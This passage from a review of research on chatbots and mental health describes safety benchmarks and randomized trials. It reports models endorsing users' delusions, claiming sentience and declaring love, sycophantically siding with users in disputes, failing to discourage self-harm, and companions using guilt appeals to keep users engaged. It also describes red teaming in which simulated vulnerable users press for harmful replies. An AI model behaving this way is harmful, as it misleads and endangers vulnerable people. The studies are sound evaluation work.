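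Agreement also can't show that the criteria are right. Reese and colleagues faulted replies for challenging a delusion, giving any advice beyond a referral or continuing to ask about the user's beliefs. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) drew its criteria from ten professional guidelines and therapy manuals, and listed appropriately challenging a client's thinking as part of good care. A reply that gently questions a belief could fail one set of criteria and pass the other, even if both judges applied their instructions correctly.

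### Earlier models and fixed prompts

Moore and colleagues tested models that were current in April 2025, such as GPT-4o. In one experiment, they adapted an instrument from US surveys on the stigma of mental illness. In another, they sent the models messages showing suicidal thoughts, hallucinations, delusions, mania or obsessive-compulsive symptoms. According to Reese and colleagues, GPT-4o judged whether each reply was appropriate by answering a yes-or-no question written for that message. They also report that two people checked GPT-4o's results.

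The models expressed stigma toward people with mental health conditions and responded inappropriately to serious symptoms, sometimes encouraging delusional thinking. Larger and newer models had the same problems. The researchers had given the models a summary of good practice from their guidelines to help them perform as well as possible, so missing guidance doesn't explain the failures. Moore and colleagues didn't intend the experiments as a benchmark, because "therapy is not a multiple choice test," but they concluded that LLMs should not replace therapists.

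In October 2025, Zainab Iftikhar and colleagues at Brown University published *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, which identified 15 ethical risks. Like the earlier study, it concerns models from 2025 or earlier. Neither study can establish how a 2026 model behaves, but newer tests can check for the problems they found.

### Judging urgency from a single message

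A more recent test with fixed messages, *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026), examines triage, the decision about how soon someone needs care. An LLM wrote 112 case descriptions, and a psychiatrist checked them all. The cases covered four levels of urgency: routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 24 to 48 hours, and immediate assessment. The chatbots received each case as one message, typically about 560 words, containing every fact they needed.

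The chatbots underestimated 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time recommending care within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. They often recognized that the person was deteriorating badly, but reasoned that without active suicidal intent, violence or another classic sign, the case could wait. They expressed high confidence in all 23 answers, so a user would have had no warning that the advice was doubtful.

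However, 763 of the 786 wrong answers recommended care that was too urgent. Accuracy was lowest for people who needed an assessment within a week, at 19.6%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Some of those cases were debatable, since clinicians agreed less on the middle levels of urgency than on the extremes. But the chatbots were also least accurate at this level when only cases where at least three-quarters of clinicians agreed were counted.

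Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to exaggerate urgency more often. Exaggerating urgency is safer for the individual user than missing an emergency, but it wastes emergency services and may teach users to ignore the advice. The test also removed much of the difficulty of real triage, where people rarely volunteer everything relevant in one message and a chatbot that doesn't ask questions will have less information.

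### K-Bench

*K-Bench*, which Vowels, Vowels and colleagues released in September 2026, tests whether chatbots do ask. It covers 33 models from 14 providers in 125 configurations, each combining a model with particular instructions and a setting for how much it reasons before replying. Every configuration talks to the same 200 simulated patients, played by GPT-4o, for up to 20 turns each. Of these patients, 160 face one or more of four risks: suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. The other 40 face none.

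The cases are based on accounts from people who had lived through such problems. The researchers varied details such as history, severity, sources of support and willingness to talk. A patient may begin by describing a difficult relationship and only later disclose suicidal thoughts, and perhaps heavy drinking.

The scoring has 47 components in seven areas. Most are scored yes (1), partly (0.5) or no (0), and the totals are converted to scores out of 100. A combined-risk score covers clinical judgment and risk exploration. Clinical judgment means recognizing the danger and interpreting it properly. Risk exploration means finding out more, such as what triggers the thoughts, what protects the person and whether they are safe now. The overall score also includes ethics, supportiveness, psychological knowledge, cultural competence and respect for the user's autonomy.

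| Score out of 100 | Average of 125 configurations | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical judgment | 99.8 | 77.0 | 100.0 |
| Risk exploration | 79.9 | 22.1 | 93.1 |
| Combined risk | 89.7 | 52.4 | 96.1 |
| Supportive conversation | 99.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 |
| Suicide cases | 89.3 | 44.7 | 96.4 |
| Domestic violence cases | 88.9 | 51.1 | 96.9 |

GPT-5.5 had the best overall score, 98.96, and Claude Fable 5 had the best combined-risk score, 96.11. Seven of the 125 configurations scored above 95 on combined risk, and all seven used OpenAI or Anthropic models. Almost every model was supportive, so warmth was a poor indicator of quality here. The weaker models stood out for asking too few questions. The average overall score was only slightly lower when the danger was imminent (96.4) than when it was low (96.8).

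Vowels and colleagues also compared a minimal instruction to be "a helpful assistant" with a therapeutic prompt that called for warmth, reflective listening and short, focused questions. The therapeutic prompt raised the combined-risk score in 24 of 61 matched pairs and lowered it in 37, with an average gain of only 0.11 points. It helped some weak models considerably. IBM's small Granite 4.0 H Micro gained 17.91 points but still reached only 70.30. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super lost 6.09 points in one setting. The prompt instructed models to let risk emerge through the conversation and did not authorize them to screen for it, which may be why some good models lost points for exploration.

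More reasoning didn't reliably help either. It improved the combined-risk score in 9 of 30 matched pairs and lowered it in 21. The average change was −0.58 points, too small to distinguish from no effect. Claude Fable 5 gained 2.93 points with the minimal prompt, while one Grok 4.3 configuration lost 4.60. A company therefore can't assume that a kinder prompt or more reasoning makes a model safer, and has to test the exact combination it plans to release.

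#### How far to trust the K-Bench judge

Six clinicians rated 151 transcripts, with at least three ratings for each, and the researchers combined these into a consensus. The judge, a fixed version of GPT-4o, matched the consensus on 94.2% of 6,751 items. Pairs of clinicians agreed on 89.4%. Vowels and colleagues conclude that the judge applied the criteria more consistently than individual clinicians did.

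That comparison favors the judge, because it is easier to agree with a consensus than with a single clinician. Suppose three clinicians each answer a yes-or-no item correctly 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them will agree 82% of the time. Their majority will be right about 97% of the time, so an equally accurate fourth clinician will match it about 88% of the time. The judge's agreement rate can therefore be five or six points higher even if the judge is no better than one clinician.

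The 94.2% also comes from the transcripts on which the researchers calibrated the judge, and it doesn't adjust for chance as kappa does. Raw agreement can be high by chance when nearly every answer is the same. The judge matched the consensus on 100% of clinical judgment items, where most models earn full marks. It matched on 87.0% of risk exploration items, where the models' scores differ most.

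The hardest task was rating the severity of suicide risk. Clinicians agreed with each other 65.7% of the time, and the judge matched their consensus 77.5% of the time. Across the four risks, most disagreements were between neighboring levels, especially high and imminent. An earlier benchmark, VERA-MH, covers only how chatbots detect and respond to suicide risk over a conversation. According to Vowels and colleagues, it uses 90 simulated conversations of 20 turns and includes models from three providers, and its judge also agreed with a consensus better than clinicians agreed with each other.

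The researchers checked whether the simulated patients were realistic by comparing their wording with 50 real conversations between people and a voice chatbot called Amanda, and found substantial overlap. But none of the real conversations involved risk, because the original studies had excluded users in danger. The check therefore supports the realism of ordinary talk, but can't establish that real people disclose suicidal thoughts the way GPT-4o's simulated patients do.

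The test cases and judge instructions are secret so that developers can't train models to pass. This makes high scores more meaningful, but it also means outsiders can't inspect the cases. Kivira Health partly funded the work, and its chief technology officer co-led the study.

### Simulated users who push for a bad reply

In red teaming, testers try to make a system fail, whereas K-Bench patients only disclose their problems and let the chatbot respond. SIM-VAIL, an audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, automates red teaming. Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays a user with one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as getting a false belief validated or a risky plan approved. It plans its messages to draw out a safety failure. The conversation ends when Claude classifies the attempt as successful, or after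 ten turns.

Across 810 conversations with nine chatbots, simulated users with psychosis or mania received the most concerning replies, and those with obsessive-compulsive disorder received the fewest. A simulated user with the same aims but no mental health problem received less concerning replies. This fits the researchers' main idea that encouragement or reassurance harmless to most people can reinforce a vulnerable user's specific problem. For example, someone in a manic episode who announces a grand plan needs a different answer from someone excited about a new job.

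Replies also became more concerning as conversations went on, and the increase was steepest for mania and psychosis. The test's design would produce some of this increase, because the simulated user keeps pressing and stops once it gets a bad enough reply. Some conversations recovered after a worrying stretch, and intervening at early signs of escalation reduced the risk.

On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is clearly harmful, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. Newer models generally did better than their predecessors, except for Grok. Because Claude models also played the users and judged the responses, the researchers repeated the test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Its average rose to 1.9. That is still lower than GPT-5's 3.02, but the two scores come from different judges and simulated users, so they don't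 fully rule out favoritism.

In *MHSafeEval*, Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) used an adversarial search to draw harmful replies from all eight models they tested. Such results prove that the failures exist and give developers something to fix, but they can't show how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

### DelusionEval

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, August 2026) uses real conversations instead. The benchmark consists of 589 conversation histories, covering 12,591 messages, from 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm linked to their chatbot use. Most of the original replies came from GPT-4o. The researchers removed identifying details, cut the logs into passages of up to 20 messages, and replayed each passage so that the tested model had to answer every user message in turn.

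GPT-5.1 judged the replies for 16 behaviors. Most are undesirable, such as endorsing a delusion, claiming sentience, expressing romantic interest or telling the user that their ideas have grand significance. Two, discouraging self-harm and discouraging violence, are protective. GPT-5.1 rated each reply from 0 to 10 for how clearly it showed the behavior, and a reply counted if its rating reached a cutoff of 5, 7 or 9, depending on the behavior. A model's score for a behavior is the percentage of its judged replies in that behavior's passages that reached the cutoff.

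| Model | Endorses a delusion | Misrepresents its sentience | Shows romantic interest | Discourages self-harm (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 24.2% | 10.7% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 71.9% | 37.4% |
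| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.9% | 10.7% | 5.7% |
| Original replies | 85.4% | 81.1% | 90.8% | 28.0% |

Newer models weren't consistently safer. GPT-5.4 improved greatly on GPT-4o, but GPT-4o was worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo on delusions and on relationship behaviors such as declaring love. Larger models weren't consistently safer either. Claude Haiku 4.5 expressed romantic interest about a third as often as the larger Claude Opus 4.7. The small Qwen3.5-9B avoided most undesirable behaviors but almost never discouraged self-harm.

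Extra reasoning changed little. In one case, a larger Qwen model treated the exchange as fiction. It wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but could be alive within the story through the user's love. It then wrote a declaration of devotion to the user, who wanted to travel the world telling people about its "inception."

In earlier checks on the same behaviors, GPT-5.1 matched the majority of human raters on 79.8% of messages, with a kappa of .51. Since about one judgment in five was wrong, a difference of a few points between two models means little. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 on endorsing delusions is far too large to dismiss as rating error.

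All the tested models endorsed delusions less often than the original chatbots had, but this isn't good evidence of progress. The researchers had picked passages in which the original replies clearly showed the behavior, so nearly any new replies would look better. Even GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, scored lower when retested. Its new replies averaged 50.3% on the four behaviors in the delusional category, compared with 86.2% for the original replies. The original products may also have had memories of earlier chats or special instructions that the replay lacked, in which case the test would underestimate the problem in real use.

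#### What longer conversations change

The main test gives a model at most 20 messages. To find out whether a longer history matters, Moore and colleagues added earlier messages from the same conversations and tested GPT-5.4 again. GPT-5.4 had the best record of any tested model family at discouraging self-harm when users expressed suicidal thoughts, but its replies failed to do so 30.0% of the time with the short history and 41.1% with 350 more messages.

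One explanation is that a longer history contains more bad replies for the model to imitate. The researchers tried to separate this from length by accounting for how often the earlier chatbot messages showed the same behavior. With each additional 100 messages, delusional replies still rose by about 4 percentage points and relationship replies by about 6, while discouraging harm fell by about 4. There was no clear effect on sycophancy or facilitating harm.

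The rise from 30.0% to 41.1% deserves some caution because the two percentages don't come from exactly the same set of passages. Only conversations with at least 350 earlier messages could supply the longer version. The self-harm passages also came from only six people. The judge considers each reply separately, so a model that urged a user to seek help and then answered a follow-up question would get credit only for the first reply. This could inflate the failure rate at any length, but it wouldn't obviously explain an increase.

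If the effect holds up, short tests such as K-Bench (20 turns) and SIM-VAIL (ten turns) will tend to overstate how safely a chatbot behaves after weeks of conversation.

### Why K-Bench and DelusionEval look so different

The two benchmarks can disagree widely about the same models. On K-Bench, with the minimal prompt and no extra reasoning, Grok 4.20 scored 98.32 overall and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 97.67. On DelusionEval, Grok endorsed delusions about five times as often as Claude did. Someone who saw only the K-Bench scores would have little reason to prefer Claude and might choose Grok.

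The benchmarks test different dangers. K-Bench covers suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, but not delusions. Whether a model asks about these risks accounts for much of the difference in scores. DelusionEval mostly tests for agreement, flattery and claims of love or consciousness. A chatbot that questions a suicidal user carefully can still affirm another user's delusion, such as the belief that he has discovered the structure of the multiverse.

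The tests also differ in when the tested model joins the conversation. In K-Bench it writes every chatbot reply, and a cautious start can keep the rest of the conversation from going wrong. In DelusionEval it takes over from another chatbot that may already have accepted a name, a romance and a cosmic mission. The analysis by Mehta and colleagues suggested that chatbots tend to stay consistent with what they have already written, and here the tested model inherits statements it might never have made. DelusionEval scores therefore measure how well a model recovers from a bad conversation, which matters to someone who switches models halfway through, but they may overstate how often it would get into one on its own.

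Differences in scoring widen the gap between the two benchmarks' results. K-Bench scores each conversation as a whole, so a model gets credit if it asks the right question at some point, and the overall score averages risk with areas where nearly all models do well. DelusionEval counts individual replies in passages that researchers chose because something had gone wrong. The 98 and the 62% therefore do not conflict, because neither estimates how often a chatbot behaves badly in ordinary use. That would require a representative sample of conversations, which neither benchmark has.

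Both studies tested models through programming interfaces, without the memory, content filters or crisis messages that a finished app may add. Kirgis and colleagues have compared ChatGPT's app with its programming interface on simulated delusional conversations. More such comparisons would show how far benchmark scores apply to the products people use.

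## Controlled experiments with human users

Researchers can use a benchmark to identify replies that look dangerous, but they need human participants to find out how such replies affect people. In a randomized trial, they randomly assign each participant to a particular chatbot or to none. If the groups are large enough, they start out about equally lonely on average, so a later difference in loneliness is probably due to the assignment and not to lonely people seeking out chatbots.

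Random assignment supports causal conclusions only about differences between the randomly assigned groups. If participants choose how long to chat, comparing heavy users with light users has the same weakness as a survey, even within a trial, because the two groups may already have differed in other ways. The result also depends on what the comparison group does. The same chatbot might seem helpful when compared with being on a waiting list but disappointing when compared with talking to a friend.

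### A month with a relationship-seeking chatbot

Kirk and colleagues, mainly at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, ran two trials with 3,534 people in total to find out what happens when a chatbot tries harder to form a relationship. A strongly relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, describes feelings and experiences as if it had them, gradually discloses more about "itself" and shows interest in the user's life.

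Written instructions can produce this style, but a user can undo them by asking the chatbot to act more like a tool. The researchers instead used a steering vector, which adjusts the model's internal activity directly. As an LLM processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers. The researchers generated thousands of pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. They then trained a fixed list of numbers, v. Adding v at a particular layer makes the first kind of reply more likely, and subtracting it makes the second kind more likely. During a conversation, the software applied this rule at that layer:

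adjusted activity = original activity + λ × v

The multiplier λ controls how strongly the model (Meta's Llama-3.1-70B) seeks a relationship with the user. At 0, the model behaves as usual. The trials set λ to −1 (the coldest), −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 (the warmest). In a preliminary study, 297 people perceived the model as steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, and its responses lost little coherence.

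The main trial recruited 2,028 British adults, a sample that matched the census on age, gender and race. Each participant talked to one version of the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial also randomized whether they discussed personal and emotional matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. About 91% of those who began the conversations finished the trial, and dropout did not differ between versions. In the second trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

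Most of the results below are on scales from 0 to 100. They compare the two warm versions (λ above 0) with the two cold ones (λ below 0).

#### Fading appeal and growing attachment

In the first session, participants found the warm versions about 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to about 4 points, because people tired of the warm chatbots and came to like the cold ones more. They rated both kinds about equally helpful throughout.

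Every Friday, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. Averaged over the month, sadness was 6 points higher with the warm versions. It also rose with every version, by about 2 points a week, and slightly faster with warmer ones. This rise came mainly from the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Attached users would be expected to feel sadder then, but participants may also have understood the question differently, since "finished this week" now meant finished for good.

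Participants also rated the warm chatbots about 10 points higher on how well they felt understood. This feeling declined over the month, and faster with warmer versions, even as participants became sadder about leaving the chatbot.

Questionnaires can exaggerate attachment, so the researchers added a test of behavior. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or leave immediately. Although saying goodbye took extra time and pay was fixed, 44% chose to do so. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as after a single session, but participants were not randomly assigned to the two trials. Goodbyes were also common with the coldest version, so the warm and cold groups did not differ significantly overall. Some of the goodbyes may have been ordinary politeness.

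Users' engagement, attachment, sense of the chatbot as a friend and desire for future AI companionship all peaked at a warmth level of λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues compare the drop to the "uncanny valley," the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. They also scored the warmth of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the median 2025 model matched a λ of about 0.28, already fairly close to the peak.

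Individual participants showed different patterns that the averages don't capture. For 23% of participants, liking for the chatbot fell while sadness at parting rose, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a signal of dependency forming. They estimate one additional case for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 who had emotional conversations with a warm version instead of policy debates with a cold one. The classification depends on whether the two ratings rose or fell, so small changes count as much as large ones. It doesn't establish that anyone struggled to stop using the chatbot or neglected the rest of their life.

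#### Well-being and beliefs about AI

Warm versions lifted people's mood about 2.5 points more than cold ones immediately after a conversation, but the advantage shrank over the month and did not lead to lasting health benefits. The researchers combined standard questionnaires into one score for emotional health, mainly depression, anxiety and general well-being, and another for social health, mainly loneliness and connection to others. They measured differences in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people's scores typically vary.

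After four weeks, the warm and cold groups differed by 0.00 SD in emotional health (95% CI −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 SD in social health (95% CI −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow, so a month of extra warmth probably changed neither score by more than about 0.1 SD for the average British adult.

The main trial can't show whether using a chatbot helps, because everyone in it used one. The nearest comparison is with the people who had a single session, but researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials. People who discussed emotional matters for a month ended up with about the same emotional health as the single-session group, and people who debated policy did slightly better.

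In the main trial, which assigned topics at random, the emotional-conversation group finished 0.06 standard deviations below the policy group in emotional health, a very small difference. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the emotional conversations took up time participants might have spent on something more useful. Daily attention to one's problems could also make them more noticeable.

Participants' beliefs changed more. They rated warm versions about 14 points closer to "friend" on a tool-to-friend scale, though on average they still saw the chatbot as more of a tool. After a month with a warm version, they also rated AI assistants in general as seeming 11 points more conscious. Their belief that AI really is conscious and can feel was 5 points higher, although most still thought it was not. A single session had no detectable effect on this belief a month later.

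The steering vector also changed how sycophantic the model was. On benchmark questions, the average sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, a somewhat wider range than participants experienced. The trial therefore tested warmth and agreement together, and its results can't establish which of them made people attached.

### Time spent with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The trial randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants sent more than 300,000 messages.

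Fang and colleagues described some differences between these groups in the first version of their paper, from March 2025. In the abstract of the October 2025 revision, they reported no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The randomized part of the study therefore gives no good evidence that a more expressive voice or more personal topics made people lonelier or more dependent.

Participants who chose to use the chatbot more finished the month lonelier, socialized less with other people, and had more emotional dependence and problematic use. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, point out that these associations are small, with no coefficient larger than 0.06 in either direction.

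Participants were not randomly assigned how long to talk beyond the minimum, so a link between heavy use and loneliness may have another cause. A breakup in the second week, for example, could lead someone to chat for an hour every night and also make them lonelier. Heavy use could still do harm, but to test that, researchers would have to assign the talking time, perhaps by capping one group at five minutes a day and asking another to talk for an hour.

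Average loneliness and socializing both fell slightly across the whole sample over the four weeks. Because every participant used a chatbot, the study cannot show whether ChatGPT caused these changes.

A smaller experiment by Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), summarized by Guingrich and Graziano, came closer to assigning people to use a chatbot. This is a different team from the one that simulated delusional spirals. For five weeks, the researchers encouraged 89 people to have social and emotional conversations with a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day, while 60 others used AI and the internet as they normally would. The first group grew more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it, and reported a growing preference for spending time with other people.

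### Replika against word games

Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 American adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or, in the comparison group, playing the New York Times word games Wordle, Connections and the Mini Crossword. Participants uploaded time-stamped screenshots as proof. The analysis covers the 155 people who finished, 78 with Replika and 77 with the games.

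The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how much they thought the daily task had affected their relationships. However, Replika users reported a stronger desire for company, support and someone to talk to after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two weeks, but not at the end.

This finding of no overall effect is weaker than the one in the British trial. With about 78 people in each group, a study has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.45 standard deviations and will often miss smaller ones. The result is some evidence that three weeks with Replika has no large effect, helpful or harmful, but it can't rule out a modest one.

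Guingrich and Graziano argue that the overall result hides a mechanism. Replika users who began with a stronger desire for company attributed more human qualities to the chatbot (a correlation of 0.40). Users who attributed more human qualities to it reported a larger effect on their relationships (0.52), usually a positive one. In a statistical model, anthropomorphism accounted for about 57% of the link between wanting company and reporting an effect.

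The experiment randomly assigned who used Replika, but not how much they anthropomorphized it. People who enjoyed the chatbot may have rated it generously on every question. The word games give a reason to suspect this, because players who attributed human qualities to the games also reported larger effects on their relationships (a correlation of 0.33). On the separate questionnaire about social health, Replika users who anthropomorphized the chatbot more scored no differently from the rest. The mechanism is plausible, but testing it requires an experiment that varies how human the same chatbot seems and measures changes in people's social lives.

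The researchers also compared 31 more vulnerable Replika users, who had lower self-esteem and more loneliness and mental health problems, to the 47 less vulnerable users. The more vulnerable group did not report larger effects. This is mildly reassuring, but the groups were very small, and participants were told not to share sensitive information with the chatbot.

Four weeks after the trial, 65 people from each group answered questions about whether they had continued.

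| | Replika | Word games |
|---|---|---|
| Continued after the trial | 14 of 65 (22%) | 40 of 65 (62%) |
| Still going at the follow-up | 6 of 65 (9%) | 26 of 65 (40%) |

Replika was clearly less habit-forming than the games for these recruits. People who download a companion for themselves may react differently, and a habit isn't the same as emotional dependence. The follow-up measured how many people continued, so it doesn't show whether any of the six who still used Replika found it hard to stop.

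### Therapy chatbots and what they compete with

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that a generative chatbot can relieve symptoms. The researchers recruited 210 American adults with significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to four weeks of access to the chatbot, Therabot, and 104 to a waiting list.

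Depression scores, on a scale from 0 to 27, fell by an average of 6.1 points among Therabot users and 2.6 points among people on the waiting list. Anxiety scores fell by 2.3 and 0.1 points, respectively. People with a high risk of an eating disorder also improved more with Therabot, and the advantages remained at eight weeks. These differences are substantial, and they concern symptoms for which people had joined a treatment study, unlike the momentary lift in mood in the British trial.

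The waiting list shows why a comparison group is necessary, since 2.6 of the 6.1 points might have come without any chatbot. But it is a weak comparison, because Therabot users knew they were getting treatment and may have expected to improve, while people on a waiting list may put off seeking other help. The trial also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from Therabot's therapeutic content and how much would have come from any attentive program or a good self-help book.

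Staff also monitored the conversations and could step in over safety concerns. The results apply to Therabot with that supervision, and an app that gave identical replies without it might be less safe.

An active control makes the test harder by giving the other group a plausible alternative. The trial that compared a generative Woebot with a scripted one had such a control. *Generative Experiences for Digital Mental Health Interventions* (2026) used a stricter one. It compared GUIDE, a new stress-support system, with a GPT-4.1 version of cognitive restructuring, the CBT exercise of examining and revising an unhelpful thought. Both groups received AI help, so novelty and attention alone couldn't easily favor GUIDE. But participants answered the outcome questions straight after the activity, so the trial didn't test whether any benefit lasts.

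In *GenAI-DBT*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) piloted a chatbot of the same name with 45 university students. The chatbot is for practicing mindfulness skills from dialectical behavior therapy, a treatment that teaches people to manage strong emotions. Two active control groups used either a general-purpose chatbot or a static web resource. Students kept up the practice in 71.4% of weeks with GenAI-DBT, 53.3% with the web resource and 42.3% with the general-purpose chatbot. A conversation may therefore not always hold people's attention better than a web page, although the paper presents all three figures as descriptive only.

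The text of the GenAI-DBT conversations also became more positive than that of conversations with the ordinary chatbot, by 0.99 SD. With about 15 students per group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.7 SD. Tone is also a poor substitute for a measure of symptoms, and Ye and colleagues say that the pilot does not establish clinical benefit.

De Freitas describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but did not accumulate. In another study that De Freitas describes, daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a supportive chatbot. The comparison was slightly unequal because the human pairs had first met briefly in person. The second study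 still gives a reason to prefer human company where it is available, while the first experiments suggest that a chatbot relieves loneliness better than some things people do alone.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Experiments on sycophancy usually last minutes instead of weeks, and they find some of the clearest effects. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged each poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

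The researchers then measured how such agreement affects the people who receive it. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply that either supported them or sided with the human consensus. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot. The sycophantic version endorsed users about as often as commercial models did.

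| Difference between sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right (1–7 scale) | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship (1–7 scale) | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Repair meant steps such as apologizing or changing one's behavior. The effects were smaller in real conflicts, presumably because people know much more about their own quarrels than about a stranger's. They remained after the researchers accounted for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI. Cheng and colleagues conclude that anyone can be susceptible. In the imagined conflicts, they also varied whether the replies sounded human or machine-like, and the effect of sycophancy held for both styles.

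The sycophantic chatbot was also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or to raise their point of view. This offers a more specific explanation than flattery. Someone who has spent eight rounds discussing their own grievance may not have thought about how the other person felt. The finding comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs a direct test.

Because everyone in these two experiments received advice, it is unclear whether the sycophantic replies made people more self-righteous, the critical replies made them more willing to apologize, or both. The researchers also measured only intentions and did not check whether anyone later apologized. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total and again finds that a single interaction reduced willingness to take responsibility and repair a conflict.

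The "dependence" in the paper's title means something weaker than emotional dependence. People trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to consult it again. That could be how dependence begins, but people also trust and return to professionals who serve them well.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) examines weeks of use. Participants repeatedly discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic AI, which consistently made them feel good in the moment. They did not become more intellectually humble or more connected to the people in their lives, and the main finding was that interacting with other people came to feel harder and less satisfying. An honest friend may seem like hard work if people compare them with an easy, approving listener. This result is closer to the feared displacement of human relationships than anything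 in a single-session experiment.

Disputes between people rarely have a correct answer, so it is harder to prove that a sycophantic chatbot misled someone about a dispute than about the number puzzle Batista and Griffiths used.

### Why the results differ

Some of these trials appear to show that chatbots treat depression, while others appear to show no effect. Much of the disagreement arises because the trials compared chatbots with different things.

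| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | General UK public | Warmer or colder versions of one chatbot | Does seeking a relationship change the outcome? |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adult users | Text or voice, and different topics | Does the form of the conversation matter? |
| Guingrich and Graziano | US adults recruited online | Word games | Is Replika different from another daily pastime? |
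| Therabot | Adults with symptoms | Waiting list | Is supervised access better than waiting? |
| Cheng and colleagues | Adults with a conflict to discuss | Non-sycophantic replies | Does agreement change judgment? |

Therabot and the steered Llama also had different purposes. Clinicians and researchers built Therabot to deliver treatment, while Kirk and colleagues were imitating a general-purpose assistant that people happen to use for support. They say their finding about emotional conversations does not extend to AI trained for therapy. Commercial companions may differ from both, because their makers can add features that research chatbots lack. For example, De Freitas reports that guilt appeals as users logged off significantly increased engagement in an experiment with the general public.

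A trial's results depend on who takes part, because only people with symptoms can improve. Someone with severe depression can lower their score on a questionnaire by six points, which is impossible for someone who starts with a score of three. The average effect in the general population can therefore be near zero even if a tool benefits people with symptoms or harms a few of them.

Participants in most of these studies spent little time with the chatbots. Those who used Replika for ten minutes a day over 21 days spent three and a half hours with it in total, and the British participants spent about two to three and a half hours in conversation over a month. A person in a delusional spiral may exceed that in one night, so the trials cover light, regular use and provide little evidence about extreme use. Kirk and colleagues also found that people were most attracted to an intermediate level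 of warmth, which a study comparing only a very cold chatbot with a very warm one could miss.

The experiments also measure different outcomes, some of which a conversation affects more directly than others. Mood after ten minutes, or certainty about an argument the user has just described, responds quickly to a friendly reply. Loneliness after a month depends on housemates, work, health and many other things. AI companions can therefore relieve loneliness briefly after each conversation, even if a month of use leaves people as lonely as before.

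### People at high risk

These experiments largely leave out the people clinicians worry about most. The trial of the generative Woebot excluded anyone with a suicide plan or a recent attempt, and Cheng and colleagues deliberately asked about fairly low-stakes conflicts. These precautions protect participants but exclude the conversations most likely to go badly. A trial that screens out people in danger can't show whether a chatbot makes a suicidal person more or less safe, whether it worsens mania or psychosis, or whether its crisis response works when someone needs it.

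If a trial enrolls only people with mild depression, a good average result may be accurate for them but may not predict how the same encouragement affects someone in a manic episode.

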